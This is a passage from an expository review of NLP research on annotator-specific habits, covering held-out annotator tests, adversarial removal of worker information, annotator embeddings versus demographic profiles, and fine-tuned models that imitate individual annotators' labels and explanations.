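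Nie and colleagues call the differences "negligible" and conclude that their models don't rely too much on annotators' writing styles. The gap is small compared with the average 17-point drop in accuracy for OpenBookQA's occasional writers. But it's about as large as RoBERTa's lead over BERT when both were trained on all the data (53.7% against 49.3%), which few researchers would call negligible. The evidence is consistent with the models relying modestly on the particular annotators in the training set, in a dataset whose size and variety should have kept such reliance low.

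### A second adversarial dataset

The same test showed a clearer problem in a project with far fewer writers. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), a team of 20 trained annotators wrote hateful and harmless messages to fool a RoBERTa classifier. In the second of four rounds, accuracy was high when every annotator's messages appeared in both training and test, but it "dropped substantially" when the researchers held out some annotators' messages. The paper gives no figures for the drop, so it can't be compared with the one in *Adversarial NLI*.

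The researchers report that some annotators had reused templates, which could have contributed. These annotators wrote the same sentence repeatedly with only the target group changed, partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness they had found in the classifier. Repeated templates are easy to learn, so a model trained on a person's template will do well on that person's remaining messages without having learned much about hate speech. The researchers banned templates and built each round's test set so that about half the messages came from people absent from training. However, only one to four people per round wrote that half, so the scores depend heavily on how difficult their messages were.

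Tests on unseen annotators are still not routine. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for models that learn from disagreement between annotators. Every annotator in its test sets had also contributed to the training data, which the organisers list as a limitation.

### Training against a worker discriminator

Holding writers out measures how much a model depends on them but doesn't reduce that dependence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning for Chinese NER from Crowd Annotations*, tried to reduce it during training. Their task was named-entity recognition (NER), which means finding the names in a sentence and labelling each by type, such as person or brand. Undergraduates labelled the training sentences after fifteen minutes of instruction. Two experts labelled the test sentences, so the model was scored on its agreement with people who had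 supplied none of its training labels.

The students often disagreed. One sentence from a chatbot's logs was a question about whether the chatbot had mentioned the "Poetic Brother" of "Xiexie". One student marked no names, another marked only Xiexie, and a third marked only Poetic Brother. A majority vote would label the sentence as containing no names. Yang and colleagues kept every student's version as a separate training example.

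Their system has two networks, called private and common, that process the sentence. Both pass their features to a tagger, which predicts the labels. The common network's features also go to a worker discriminator, which predicts which student labelled the sentence. The discriminator also receives the student's labels, because the sentence alone isn't enough to identify someone who didn't write it.

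Training adjusts the two sides in opposite directions on a single objective:

R = −log p(labels | sentence) + log p(student | sentence, labels)

Training adjusts the networks that read the sentence and predict the labels so that R gets smaller. This requires the tagger to give the student's labels a high probability and the discriminator to give the true student a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator's own parameters to make R larger, so it gets better at identifying students. In practice, a "gradient reversal" step between the common network and the discriminator passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so a change that would have helped the discriminator hinders it instead.

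The discriminator receives the labels as input, so the common network can hinder it only by leaving out details of the sentence that help the labels reveal who wrote them. If one student never marks nicknames, for example, an unmarked nickname suggests that student was the annotator, but the discriminator can use this clue only if the features show that the sentence contains a nickname. The adversarial loss should therefore push the common network away from details that the students label differently and towards those they label alike.

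### What the gains imply

The baseline in this table is the same tagger with only the private network and no discriminator. F1 is out of 100 and counts a name as correct only if it matches the experts' version exactly.

| Dataset | Sentences | Students | Baseline F1 | With adversarial training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot dialogue | 16,948 | 43 | 84.91 | 85.99 | 1.08 |
| Product titles | 2,337 | 5 | 73.91 | 75.15 | 1.24 |
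| Shopping queries | 2,300 | 5 | 69.15 | 71.53 | 2.38 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to features that don't depend on which student labelled the text. If they're right, ordinary training had fitted some habits of individual students, which made the tagger agree less with the experts. The tagger could have picked up these habits without identifying which student had written a label. If it goes over the same sentences up to 200 times, it can memorise one student's odd label for a phrase and repeat it when the phrase comes up again.

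But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial loss. The full system also has a second network for reading the sentence, which could raise accuracy by itself, and Yang and colleagues didn't test a version with both networks and no discriminator. They also don't report how often the discriminator identified the right student, with or without the reversal step. The private network isn't trained to remove information about the student, so the tagger as a whole may still use features specific to individual students.

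Even if the discriminator had done no better than chance, that would not have proved that the information was gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of the tweet's emoji or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the tweeter's race, gender or age did not help predict the answer. (The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location.) A new classifier given only the trained network's features still identified these attributes 59% to 72% of the time, against 50% by chance.

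Elazar and Goldberg then repeated the training with an adversary that predicted the attribute. Although the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which suggested that the attribute had been removed, a new classifier trained on the finished features predicted it with 56% to 63% accuracy. For age, adversarial training lowered such a classifier's accuracy only from 59.4% to 57.3%. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, often made the attribute harder to recover but never reliably removed it.

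These attributes describe groups of authors, and the networks read the authors' own words, so the percentages don't apply to students labelling other people's sentences. The results show that features can still contain information about a person after an adversary can no longer detect it. "Worker independent" therefore describes the aim of Yang and colleagues' training better than its proven result.

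### Giving the model the annotator's identity instead

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), including one of Yang's co-authors, later took the opposite approach. In *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, they treated each annotator's labels as correct by that person's own standards. They used 5,985 English news sentences labelled by 47 people, and learned a vector for each person that sets the weights of small extra layers inside BERT. To predict the experts' labels without training on any, they gave the model the average of the 47 vectors.

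This model reached an F1 of 77.95 on the expert-labelled test set, compared with 74.36 for a similar model that did not use the annotators' identities. The difference was larger when predicting the crowd's own labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 85% of the annotations and predicted the rest, the F1 was 77.12 with the annotators' identities and 68.15 without them. The annotators therefore had stable habits that the model could learn when given their identities.

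Hiding the annotator from the model and telling it who the annotator is both beat ignoring the annotator's identity, though no study compares the two methods directly, and the two studies used different languages and models. The results are compatible, because either method can keep one person's habits from distorting predictions meant for someone else. Much of the benefit may come from limiting the influence of a few bad annotators. When Zhang and colleagues removed the ten people who agreed least with the experts, the model that ignored identity rose to 76.73 while theirs rose only to 78.23, shrinking their model's advantage from 3.6 points to 1.5.

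## Predicting a named person's labels: identity against demographics

A text doesn't show who labelled it, so a model can predict that one labeller will disagree with another only if its input also includes information about the labeller. Zhang and colleagues supplied a learned vector for each labeller, in a task where experts could give the right answers. Other experiments do the same for matters of opinion, such as whether a comment is offensive. Some also try replacing the labeller's identity with a short description of their age, gender, race and education. If members of a group tend to label alike, such a description could work even for people who aren't in the training data.

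### A vector for each annotator

In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected eight datasets that record who gave each label. Five have more than 50 annotators. Each label is a separate training example, so the same text can appear several times with different labels.

They represented annotators in two ways. An "annotator embedding" is a vector that belongs to one person and that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. For the "annotation embedding", the model learns a vector for each possible label and represents a person by averaging the vectors of the labels that person gave to other training texts. Someone who chose "negative" 60% of the time and "neutral" 40% of the time gets:

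0.6 × vector(negative) + 0.4 × vector(neutral)

The model multiplies the person's vector by a weight it computes from the vector and the text, so the person can matter more for some texts than others. It then adds the result to the start of the input, and later layers can combine it with the words.

Deng and colleagues divided each person's labels between training and test. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

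| Dataset | Annotators | Text only | With annotator embedding | With annotation embedding | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement (offensive tweets) | 819 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| Go Emotions (Reddit comments) | 82 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| Humor (the funnier of two texts) | 1,059 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| CommitmentBank (language inference) | 496 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
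| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 64.6 |

The gain on Sentiment is by far the largest. One sentence in that dataset mentions readers who had suffered blatant discrimination because of their age. On a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive), four annotators rated it −1, 0, −2 and −2. The text-only model, which has to give everyone the same answer, predicted −1 for all four. With both embeddings, BERT predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2.

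The gains disappeared when Deng and colleagues trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the rest. With both embeddings, the model was 0.5 to 0.9 points less accurate than the text-only model on four datasets, and six points less accurate on Sentiment (37.9% against 43.9%). This is unsurprising, because what the model learned was specific to the annotators it trained on. Training never adjusts a new person's vector, and a new person has no earlier labels to average.

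The text-only model scored almost as well on new annotators as on known ones, with 74.9% against 75.1% on the offensive tweets. The gap was equally small on every other dataset except Sentiment, where it was three points. The comparison is rough because the test labels differ. By contrast, the drop for the occasional writers of OpenBookQA averaged 17 points. The mixture formula predicts this difference, because the average habit that a text-only model learns from labellers should suit new people from the same pool about as well as the old ones.

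### Llama 3 with an ID or a profile

A demographic description might help predict the labels of new people, which an individual vector can't do. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets with a total of 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels. One of the five, the Sentiment dataset, is the same collection that Deng and colleagues used.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Labels per annotator |
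|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 50 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 |

The labels are points on a five-point scale, except for Safety, where the options are yes, unsure and no. Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model about 70 times the size of BERT-base. They gave it an output layer that predicts a rating, as in a reward model. Before each text, the model received one of four kinds of information about the annotator:

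| Format | Example of what precedes the text |
|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing |
| Demographics | "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree" |
| ID | "unique identifier 72" |
| Both | The ID, then the demographics |

They trained every combination of task and format 30 times with different random seeds, and chose the learning rate separately for each. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each point on the scale, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. They present the scores in plots rather than tables, on an axis running from 0.20 to 0.50, so even the best models were far from a perfect score of 1.

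On the instance split, demographics improved the score a little on all five tasks, and the annotator's ID improved it much more. Supplying both was about as good as supplying the ID alone. A smaller experiment with another model, Mistral 7B, gave the same ordering on the two tasks it covered.

The small gain from demographics looked like progress, because fine-tuning seemed to have taught the model what the attributes imply. Without fine-tuning, telling a chat version of Llama 3 to answer as a person with given attributes mostly made no difference or did slight harm, although it raised the politeness score by about three points. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun et al., 2025) also found that such prompts don't help consistently and sometimes make predictions worse.

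The results on the annotator-disjoint split contradict that. Neither demographics nor IDs produced more than a negligible gain over text alone. IDs could not have helped, because the model had not trained on the new annotators' codes, but demographics could have. If older people generally rate emails as more polite, a model that has learned this can apply it to an older person whose labels it has never seen. The test was also fairly easy in one respect. Most of its texts appeared in training with other people's labels, so for those texts the model only had to predict how a new person's labels would differ.

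A few labels from a new person may be more useful than a demographic profile. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) credits Kanclerz and colleagues with showing in 2021 that even a small number of a person's labels on highly controversial texts can make a personalised model significantly better than a general one.

### Profiles that work as IDs

Demographics helped with known people but not with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using the demographic descriptions to recognise individuals. Among the 261 annotators of the intimacy data, 16 were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 30 to 34 with a graduate degree, so his description identified him as well as an ID code would.

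They therefore returned to the instance split and scored two sets of annotators separately. The first set was everyone whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. The second was people with the most common combinations: the top five for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, the top three for safety, and the most common one for sentiment, which 86 people shared. Demographics raised the scores substantially for people with unique profiles but did not consistently raise them for people with common ones.

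If the model had learned how groups label, common profiles should have been the easiest to learn, because each comes with many people's labels. The pattern fits recognition of individuals much better. Recognizing individuals also explains why the model failed on the annotator-disjoint split, where a unique profile from training never appears again.

The result has other possible explanations. The common profiles belong mostly to white annotators, who make up much of the pool, so their labels may be close to the average that a text-only model already predicts. A description could then add little for them even if the model had learned real differences between groups. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly. The annotator-disjoint split can't fully test this, since a person with a unique profile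 is either in the training data or in the test data. But the training data does include others who share some of that person's attributes, such as other Black men or other people with graduate degrees, and a model that had learned something general from them should have done better on new annotators.

In an earlier experiment with a more direct control, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*) modelled the labels of 5,002 people who had marked social-media comments as toxic or not. Their baseline had a shared RoBERTa network and a separate output layer for each person. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or men, between the shared network and the personal layers. The control version kept the group layers but shuffled people among the groups at random.

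| Annotators | No group layers | Layers for real gender groups | Layers for shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The figures are macro-F1 out of 100. None of the differences is significant, and those for non-binary people are especially uncertain because there were only 23. The result was the same for age, education and sexual orientation. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Every version of the model had a personal layer, so the experiment shows that group membership adds little once a model has a person's own labels. This agrees with the later finding for Llama 3, but it doesn't show that the groups label alike.

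### Texts that divide annotators

Orlikowski and colleagues also tested whether the 2025 models could predict disagreement. For each task, they split the test texts at the median level of disagreement. They then used the Wasserstein distance to compare each text's predicted and actual rating distributions. This distance measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

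Orlikowski and colleagues found that the ID brought predictions closest to the real distribution on texts that divided people, while demographics helped less. The formats differed little on texts that people agreed about. With the ID, the model predicted labels for divisive texts almost as well as for uncontroversial ones, except in the offensiveness task.

A text-only model is at a disadvantage because it has to predict the same rating for everyone who rates a comment. If five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, its best prediction is 3, which is wrong by 1.6 points on average. A model with annotator IDs could do much better just by learning that two of the five usually give low ratings and two usually give high ones, without learning anything about why this comment divided them.

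### An experiment in which IDs did harm

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, seem to have found the opposite about IDs and demographics. They trained RoBERTa to predict how offensive a given person would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. The comments came from the same collection as in the 2023 experiment with group layers. Besides giving their demographics, the annotators had answered survey questions such as which kinds of site they used and whether they had been targets of toxic content. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better.

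| Information about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

Adding the ID made the predictions worse in every combination. But the original data contained no IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned a code to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person, so the code and the answers each usually identify one individual. The inputs to the model with the lowest error, 0.69, were therefore enough to identify almost everyone.

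It also follows that the code adds no information to the answers, so when adding it raised the error from 0.69 to 0.74, the model must have been using it badly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that identity doesn't matter. Its best result could come from recognising individuals, from real links between people's backgrounds and their judgements, or from both. Scoring people with unique answers separately from people with common ones would help distinguish these explanations.

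Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model makes better use of words than of arbitrary codes. Deng and colleagues had similar trouble when they simply put the annotator's ID in front of the text. Accuracy fell in 28 of 30 comparisons across six models and the five larger datasets. On Sentiment, BERT-base fell from 47.1% to 39.2% with written IDs but rose to 60.2% with trained vectors for the same annotators. Llama 3 could use written IDs, perhaps because it is a much larger model. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because BERT-base also gained from written IDs in Geva and colleagues' experiments, where it had far fewer annotators to learn.

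The amount of data per person probably matters too. Fleisig and colleagues had 20 labels from each annotator, while the 2025 datasets average at least 41. A model has to learn what an annotator's code means from that person's labels alone, but phrases such as "politically independent" recur across many people. Fleisig and colleagues' descriptions were also more detailed than the four attributes in the 2025 study. They included political stance, religion and parenthood, which may bear more directly on what someone finds offensive.

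A model with a different design can benefit from IDs on this collection of comments. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Gordon and colleagues, based on recommender systems, that did substantially better when given both demographics and IDs than when given demographics alone.

### Personal taste or label frequencies

When an annotator's ID improves predictions on new texts, the model must have learned some stable tendency of that annotator. The simplest is how often the annotator uses each label. One annotator may call half of all comments offensive and another only a tenth, even if both would rank the comments' offensiveness in the same order.

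A model's score for label k can be written as three parts:

score(k) = part from the text + part from the person + part from the combination

The middle part captures how often a person uses each label, including any general readiness to choose "offensive". The last part captures the person's taste, such as minding insults about religion but not swearing. An annotator ID can give a model either kind of information, and higher accuracy doesn't show which.

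One model has only the first two parts. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, add a person's vector to the finished vector for the text and send the sum to an output layer that all annotators share. If that layer is a plain linear one, with weights w for label k, the score is:

w · (text + person) = w · text + w · person

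In such a model, the person's contribution is the same for every text, so the model can predict that someone is more likely to choose "offensive" overall, but it can't learn what offends them.

Mokhberian and colleagues compared the simpler model with one that has a separate output layer for each person, like the baseline in the 2023 toxicity experiment. Separate layers can learn taste, because each one weighs the features of the text in its own way. The simpler model still scored higher on offensive tweets (an F1 of 77.4 against 74.2) and on a set of tweets chosen to study racial bias (80.0 against 77.7), and about the same on irony (66.2 against 66.8). They attribute the weakness of separate layers to people who contributed few labels, since each layer learns from only one person. Taste may therefore still matter, but the comparison shows that a model can predict individuals fairly well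 without representing it.

Deng and colleagues' annotation embeddings are averages of label vectors, so all they contain about a person is how often that person used each label. On Sentiment, they raised BERT-base's accuracy by 15.8 points, and adding the annotator embedding brought the total gain to 17.5. Always guessing the person's most frequent label was right 49.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the model given the text but not the annotator's identity.

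The same holds to a lesser degree on other datasets. Label frequencies alone gave 94% of the gain from an annotator embedding on CommitmentBank, 79% on Go Emotions and 63% on Humor. On the offensive tweets, they gave a larger gain than the annotator embedding. The labels in the Humor task are "first text", "second text" and "tie", and much of the benefit there seems to come from knowing how often a person picks each one. Deng and colleagues suggest that annotator embeddings help with humour because people differ in what amuses them, which may account for some of the remaining 37%.

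These percentages could overstate the role of label frequencies. An annotator's exact mix of labels may be almost unique, and the network could then use it to identify the person, as Llama 3 apparently did with demographic profiles. The network can also combine the frequencies with the text, for instance by learning that people who rarely use the ends of the scale use them only for very strong language.

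Carelessness is another stable tendency that a model can learn from an annotator's ID. In the safety data, 104 annotators remain after the dataset's own filter for low-quality work, but the training and test sets that Orlikowski and colleagues list contain 123. If the extra 19 are those the filter removes, the ID may help on that task partly because it marks annotators who paid little attention to the conversation.

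None of the four formats in the 2025 experiment gives Llama 3 a person's label frequencies without the ID. Adding that format would show how much of the ID's large gain comes from the person's taste rather than from how often they use each label. The distinction also matters when predicting how people score chatbot responses, because a rater offset (how high someone scores in general) can improve predicted scores without changing which response the model predicts that person will prefer.

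## Telling four annotators apart by their explanations

A written explanation gives more information about why an annotator chose a label than the label alone does, and it contains the annotator's own words even when someone else wrote the text being labelled. Chen and colleagues used such explanations to test whether annotators have recognisable habits and whether a language model can learn to reproduce them. All the annotators in each dataset worked on the same items, so subject matter can't identify them, whereas it could have identified the question writers of CommonsenseQA.

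### Two datasets with explanations

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four people label 500 MultiNLI sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and explain each label in one sentence. The four were Master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's explanations with the names removed and still accepted 88.6% of their own, so most of the explanations were not momentary slips.

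The other dataset, which Chen and colleagues call R2, comes from the competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Four annotators compared 500 pairs of questions from the website Quora. They scored each pair from −5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases) and briefly explained the score.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a VariErr example in which the premise contains an official's phone number and the hypothesis changes the area code. All four annotators chose contradiction for the same reason. One wrote a full sentence saying the official's number was wrong, another spelled out both numbers, and a third wrote only "wrong phone numbers".

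### Shuffling the annotators' names

Chen and colleagues measured 20 surface features of each explanation, such as its length, its use of words like "might", and how many words it shares with the item. For each feature, they calculated the share of the variation associated with the annotator. This share averaged 3.9% on VariErr and 12.9% on R2.

Some differences between four people will appear by chance, so the researchers checked these figures with a permutation test. They kept each item's explanations and labels unchanged, randomly reassigned the annotators' names among them, and recalculated the averages, repeating this 5,000 times. The shuffled data gave average shares of only 0.6% on VariErr and 0.7% on R2 (p = 0.0002 for both datasets). After a correction for testing many features, 15 of the 20 features on VariErr and 18 on R2 still differed between annotators by more than chance would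 explain.

The test rules out item content as the cause because shuffling the names leaves each explanation with its item. If a complicated premise leads everyone to write a long explanation, those explanations stay long whoever's name is on them. Shuffling breaks only the link between one person's answers to different items, so the extra variation in the real data must come from habits that people carry from item to item.

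Those habits could still reflect which labels each annotator tends to choose. An annotator who often chooses neutral will often write that information is missing, and this will affect the features even if they explain each label just as everyone else does.

### Removing the item from the explanation

Chen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on 250 items to identify the annotator from a single answer, and tested them on the other 250. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some classifiers received the surface features, and others received an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

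| What the classifier received | VariErr | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features of the explanation | 50.2% | 76.7% |
| Embedding of the item, label and explanation | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| Embedding of the label and explanation only | 52.9% | 86.7% |
| The same embedding with the item's direction removed | 56.5% | 87.5% |

The embedding that included the item did worst because it mostly reflects what the item is about. Leaving the item's text out helped, but an explanation also repeats some of the item's content. To reduce this overlap, Chen and colleagues used a projection. Write u for the embedding of the item and v for the embedding of the label and explanation, both scaled to length 1. The new vector is:

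w = v − (v · u)u, rescaled to length 1

The dot product v · u measures how far v points in the item's direction. Multiplying u by that number gives the part of v along that direction, and subtracting this part from v leaves the part at right angles to the item. For example, if u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), then v · u = 0.8. Subtracting (0.8, 0) from v leaves (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1.

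The projection removes only one direction, so content can remain in others. To measure how much was left, Chen and colleagues used a linear model to predict the item's embedding from the answer's. On VariErr, the model explained 18% of the variation before the projection and 4.5% afterwards. Most of the improvement in recognition came from the simpler step of leaving out the item's text, which added 11 points, while the projection added less than four.

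### Averaging over many explanations

Even with the projection, the classifier misidentified the VariErr annotator more than 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues got much better results by averaging the vectors of several answers from the same person and training a classifier on the averages.

| Answers averaged | VariErr | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 100% |
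| 20 | 92.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 100% |

Each vector can be treated as the sum of a habit part, which is the same in all of a person's answers, and an item part, which points in a different direction each time. Averaging works because it leaves the habit part unchanged while the item parts partly cancel. The size of the averaged item part shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of answers. If the item part of one answer is five times as large as the habit part, the averaged item part over 50 answers is 5/√50, or about 0.7, times as large as the habit part. Content that all the items share doesn't cancel, but it is the same for every annotator and so doesn't affect which one the classifier picks.

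With 50 answers averaged, the embedding of the label and explanation reached 97.0% without the projection, so the projection was no longer needed. Even the embedding that included the item's text reached 83.9%.

Label frequencies alone can't explain the VariErr result. According to Hong and colleagues, the four annotators chose neutral between 44% and 59% of the time, and two of them differed by only four points. In a sample of 50 labels, that share varies by about seven points by chance. On R2, scoring habits probably matter more, because one annotator gave low scores 59% of the time and another gave high scores 79% of the time.

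The 96.4% figure is less precise than it looks because the test groups overlap heavily. Chen and colleagues drew 160 groups of 50 for each annotator from only about 230 answers. The figure shows that these four people differ consistently, but not how well the method would work with a hundred annotators, some of whom would probably write alike.

### Training a model to imitate one annotator

Chen and colleagues next tested whether two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, could produce the label and explanation that a given annotator would write for a new item. They used 300 items for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing, and compared three approaches.

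Prompting does not change the model's weights. The prompt contains an annotator's ID and either 50 of their earlier answers, a profile of the annotator, or both. The model writes the profile from the 50 answers, summarizing how the annotator labels and writes.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model by training a separate adapter for each annotator. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to the model's original weights, which stay fixed. Each adapter was trained only on its annotator's answers, which numbered between 251 and 282 for VariErr and 300 for R2.

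Cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO) continues training each adapter on pairs of answers to the same item, with the target annotator's answer preferred and another annotator's rejected, even when both are correct. For example, Weber-Genzel and colleagues show an item whose premise says newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, while the hypothesis says they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral. One explained that the text gives only the low end of the price, and the other that it doesn't give the maximum. When training an adapter for either annotator, CAPO would treat that annotator's explanation as preferred and the other's as rejected.

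The loss for each pair is:

loss = −log sigmoid(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

Here r(answer) is the log of the answer's probability under the model being trained, minus the log of its probability under the adapter that training started from. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference between the two answers' values of r counts. The formula is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, with r in place of the reward. Both values of r start at zero, and the loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

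On VariErr, both answers in a pair had to have the same label, and on R2 their scores could differ by at most one point. This pushes the adapter to learn how a person explains decisions, not just which ones they make. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) had used a similar idea to train representations of writing style. It contrasted texts by different authors from the same conversation so that topic would be a less useful clue.

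### How good the imitations were

Decision accuracy in the table is how often the model gave the target annotator's label or exact score. Attribution accuracy is how often another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched a generated answer to the target annotator's answer. DeepSeek received the generated answer and the four humans' answers to the same item, in shuffled order, and picked the human answer most similar to the generated one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

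| Model and method | VariErr decision | VariErr attribution | R2 decision | R2 attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, ID only | 47.2% | 23.7% | 29.2% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3, examples and profile | 54.5% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3, adapter | 63.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, adapter with CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% | 45.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.2, ID only | 31.5% | 26.5% | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.2, examples and profile | 41.2% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 37.0% |
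| Llama 3.2, adapter | 51.2% | 28.2% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2, adapter with CAPO | 51.2% | 29.7% | 46.0% | 53.0% |

The label accuracies on VariErr are weak evidence that the models learned anything about individuals. About 52% of all labels are neutral, so always answering neutral would do roughly as well as Llama's adapters. Hong and colleagues' breakdown of agreement implies that any two annotators chose the same label about two thirds of the time. Qwen3's adapters therefore matched their targets about as often as another annotator would have.

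Attribution was much better on R2 than on VariErr, where the best result was only eight points above chance. One VariErr answer is often too little to identify even a human annotator, so Chen and colleagues also averaged groups of 20 generated answers and gave them to a classifier trained on the humans' answers. On VariErr, this classifier gave the intended annotator an average probability of 0.85 for Qwen3's adapters and 0.91 for Llama's, compared with 0.95 for real answers. Prompting with examples and a profile reached 0.49 for Qwen3 and 0.26 for Llama, the latter close to chance.

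The evidence that CAPO improves on ordinary adapters is weaker. Its lead in the group test is statistically significant on R2 but small and uncertain on VariErr. The attribution results on VariErr also depend on which version of the trained model is tested. Chen and colleagues kept the version whose answers on the development set a group classifier recognised best. If they had chosen by development loss instead, Llama's attribution accuracy with CAPO would have been 27.3%, slightly below the 28.2% with ordinary adapters.

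Human validation gave similar results. Two people read generated explanations for 50 VariErr items and judged whether the target annotator might plausibly have written each one. Both rejected more than half of every method's explanations. The first accepted 45.5% of CAPO's, 43.5% of the ordinary adapters' and 27.0% of those from prompting. The second accepted 46.0%, 45.5% and 45.0%. Both ranked the methods in the same order, but CAPO's lead over ordinary adapters was four explanations out of 200 for the first reader and one for the second.

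Prompting did poorly partly because the models were small. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, matched 65.5% of VariErr labels when prompted with examples and a profile, more than any of the adapters. But its group score was only 0.54, so predicting someone's labels and writing like that person are partly separate skills. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, also found examples much more useful with a trained 12-billion-parameter model. Increasing the number of examples from an annotator from one to about 30, enough to fill the prompt, lowered the model's error from 0.216 to 0.119 on the R2 questions and from 0.321 to 0.270 on VariErr. Removing the annotators' demographics from the prompt made no significant difference.

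### Recognisable but not faithful

An imitation can resemble its target more than it resembles three other people and still be a poor likeness. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, Sawant (2026) prompted a model to write in the style of 50 bloggers and compared the results using a program trained to recognise authors. The program could identify which generated texts had the same target. But the texts' similarity to the target's real posts averaged about 0.5, lower than the 0.63 between posts by two different humans and the 0.76 between posts by the same human. The model wrote differently for each blogger, but always in a style closer to its own than to the blogger's.

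High scores can also come from copying. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six recent models to imitate product reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than human authors repeat themselves.

Both studies tested prompting. Adapters may do better, but they can also exaggerate annotators' habits. When Chen and colleagues let CAPO use pairs with different labels, Llama's VariErr answers were slightly more recognisable to the group classifier than the annotators' own. They interpret such scores as a sign that the model has amplified the annotators' habits rather than reproduced them more authentically.

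### One model for all four annotators

Because each adapter was trained on only one person's answers, it could learn that person's habits without learning to tell people apart. Chen and colleagues also trained a single adapter on all four annotators' answers, with an ID in the prompt to show whose answer to produce. In the group test on VariErr, this shared adapter scored 0.31 for Qwen3 and 0.26 for Llama, close to the 0.25 expected by chance. On R2, where the annotators differ more, it scored 0.80 for Qwen3 but only 0.31 for Llama.

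The shared adapter did learn the task. With Llama, it matched 57.5% of VariErr labels, six points more than the separate adapters, probably because it had about four times as much training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned an average way of answering and made little use of the ID. So a model can mostly blend annotators together even when its training data includes an ID for each person and habits that are nearly perfectly recognisable over 50 answers.

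Separate adapters avoid this problem, but each requires hundreds of answers with explanations from one person. Chen and colleagues did not test annotators who were absent from training, and a few answers from a new person would not be enough to train such an adapter.

### Reasoning or wording

Some of the annotators' habits are obvious from their wording. In VariErr, one annotator writes long explanations that refer to "the context" and "the statement". Another keeps writing that something is "not clear", a third favours "could" and "maybe", and the fourth often writes just "irrelevant" or "no info".

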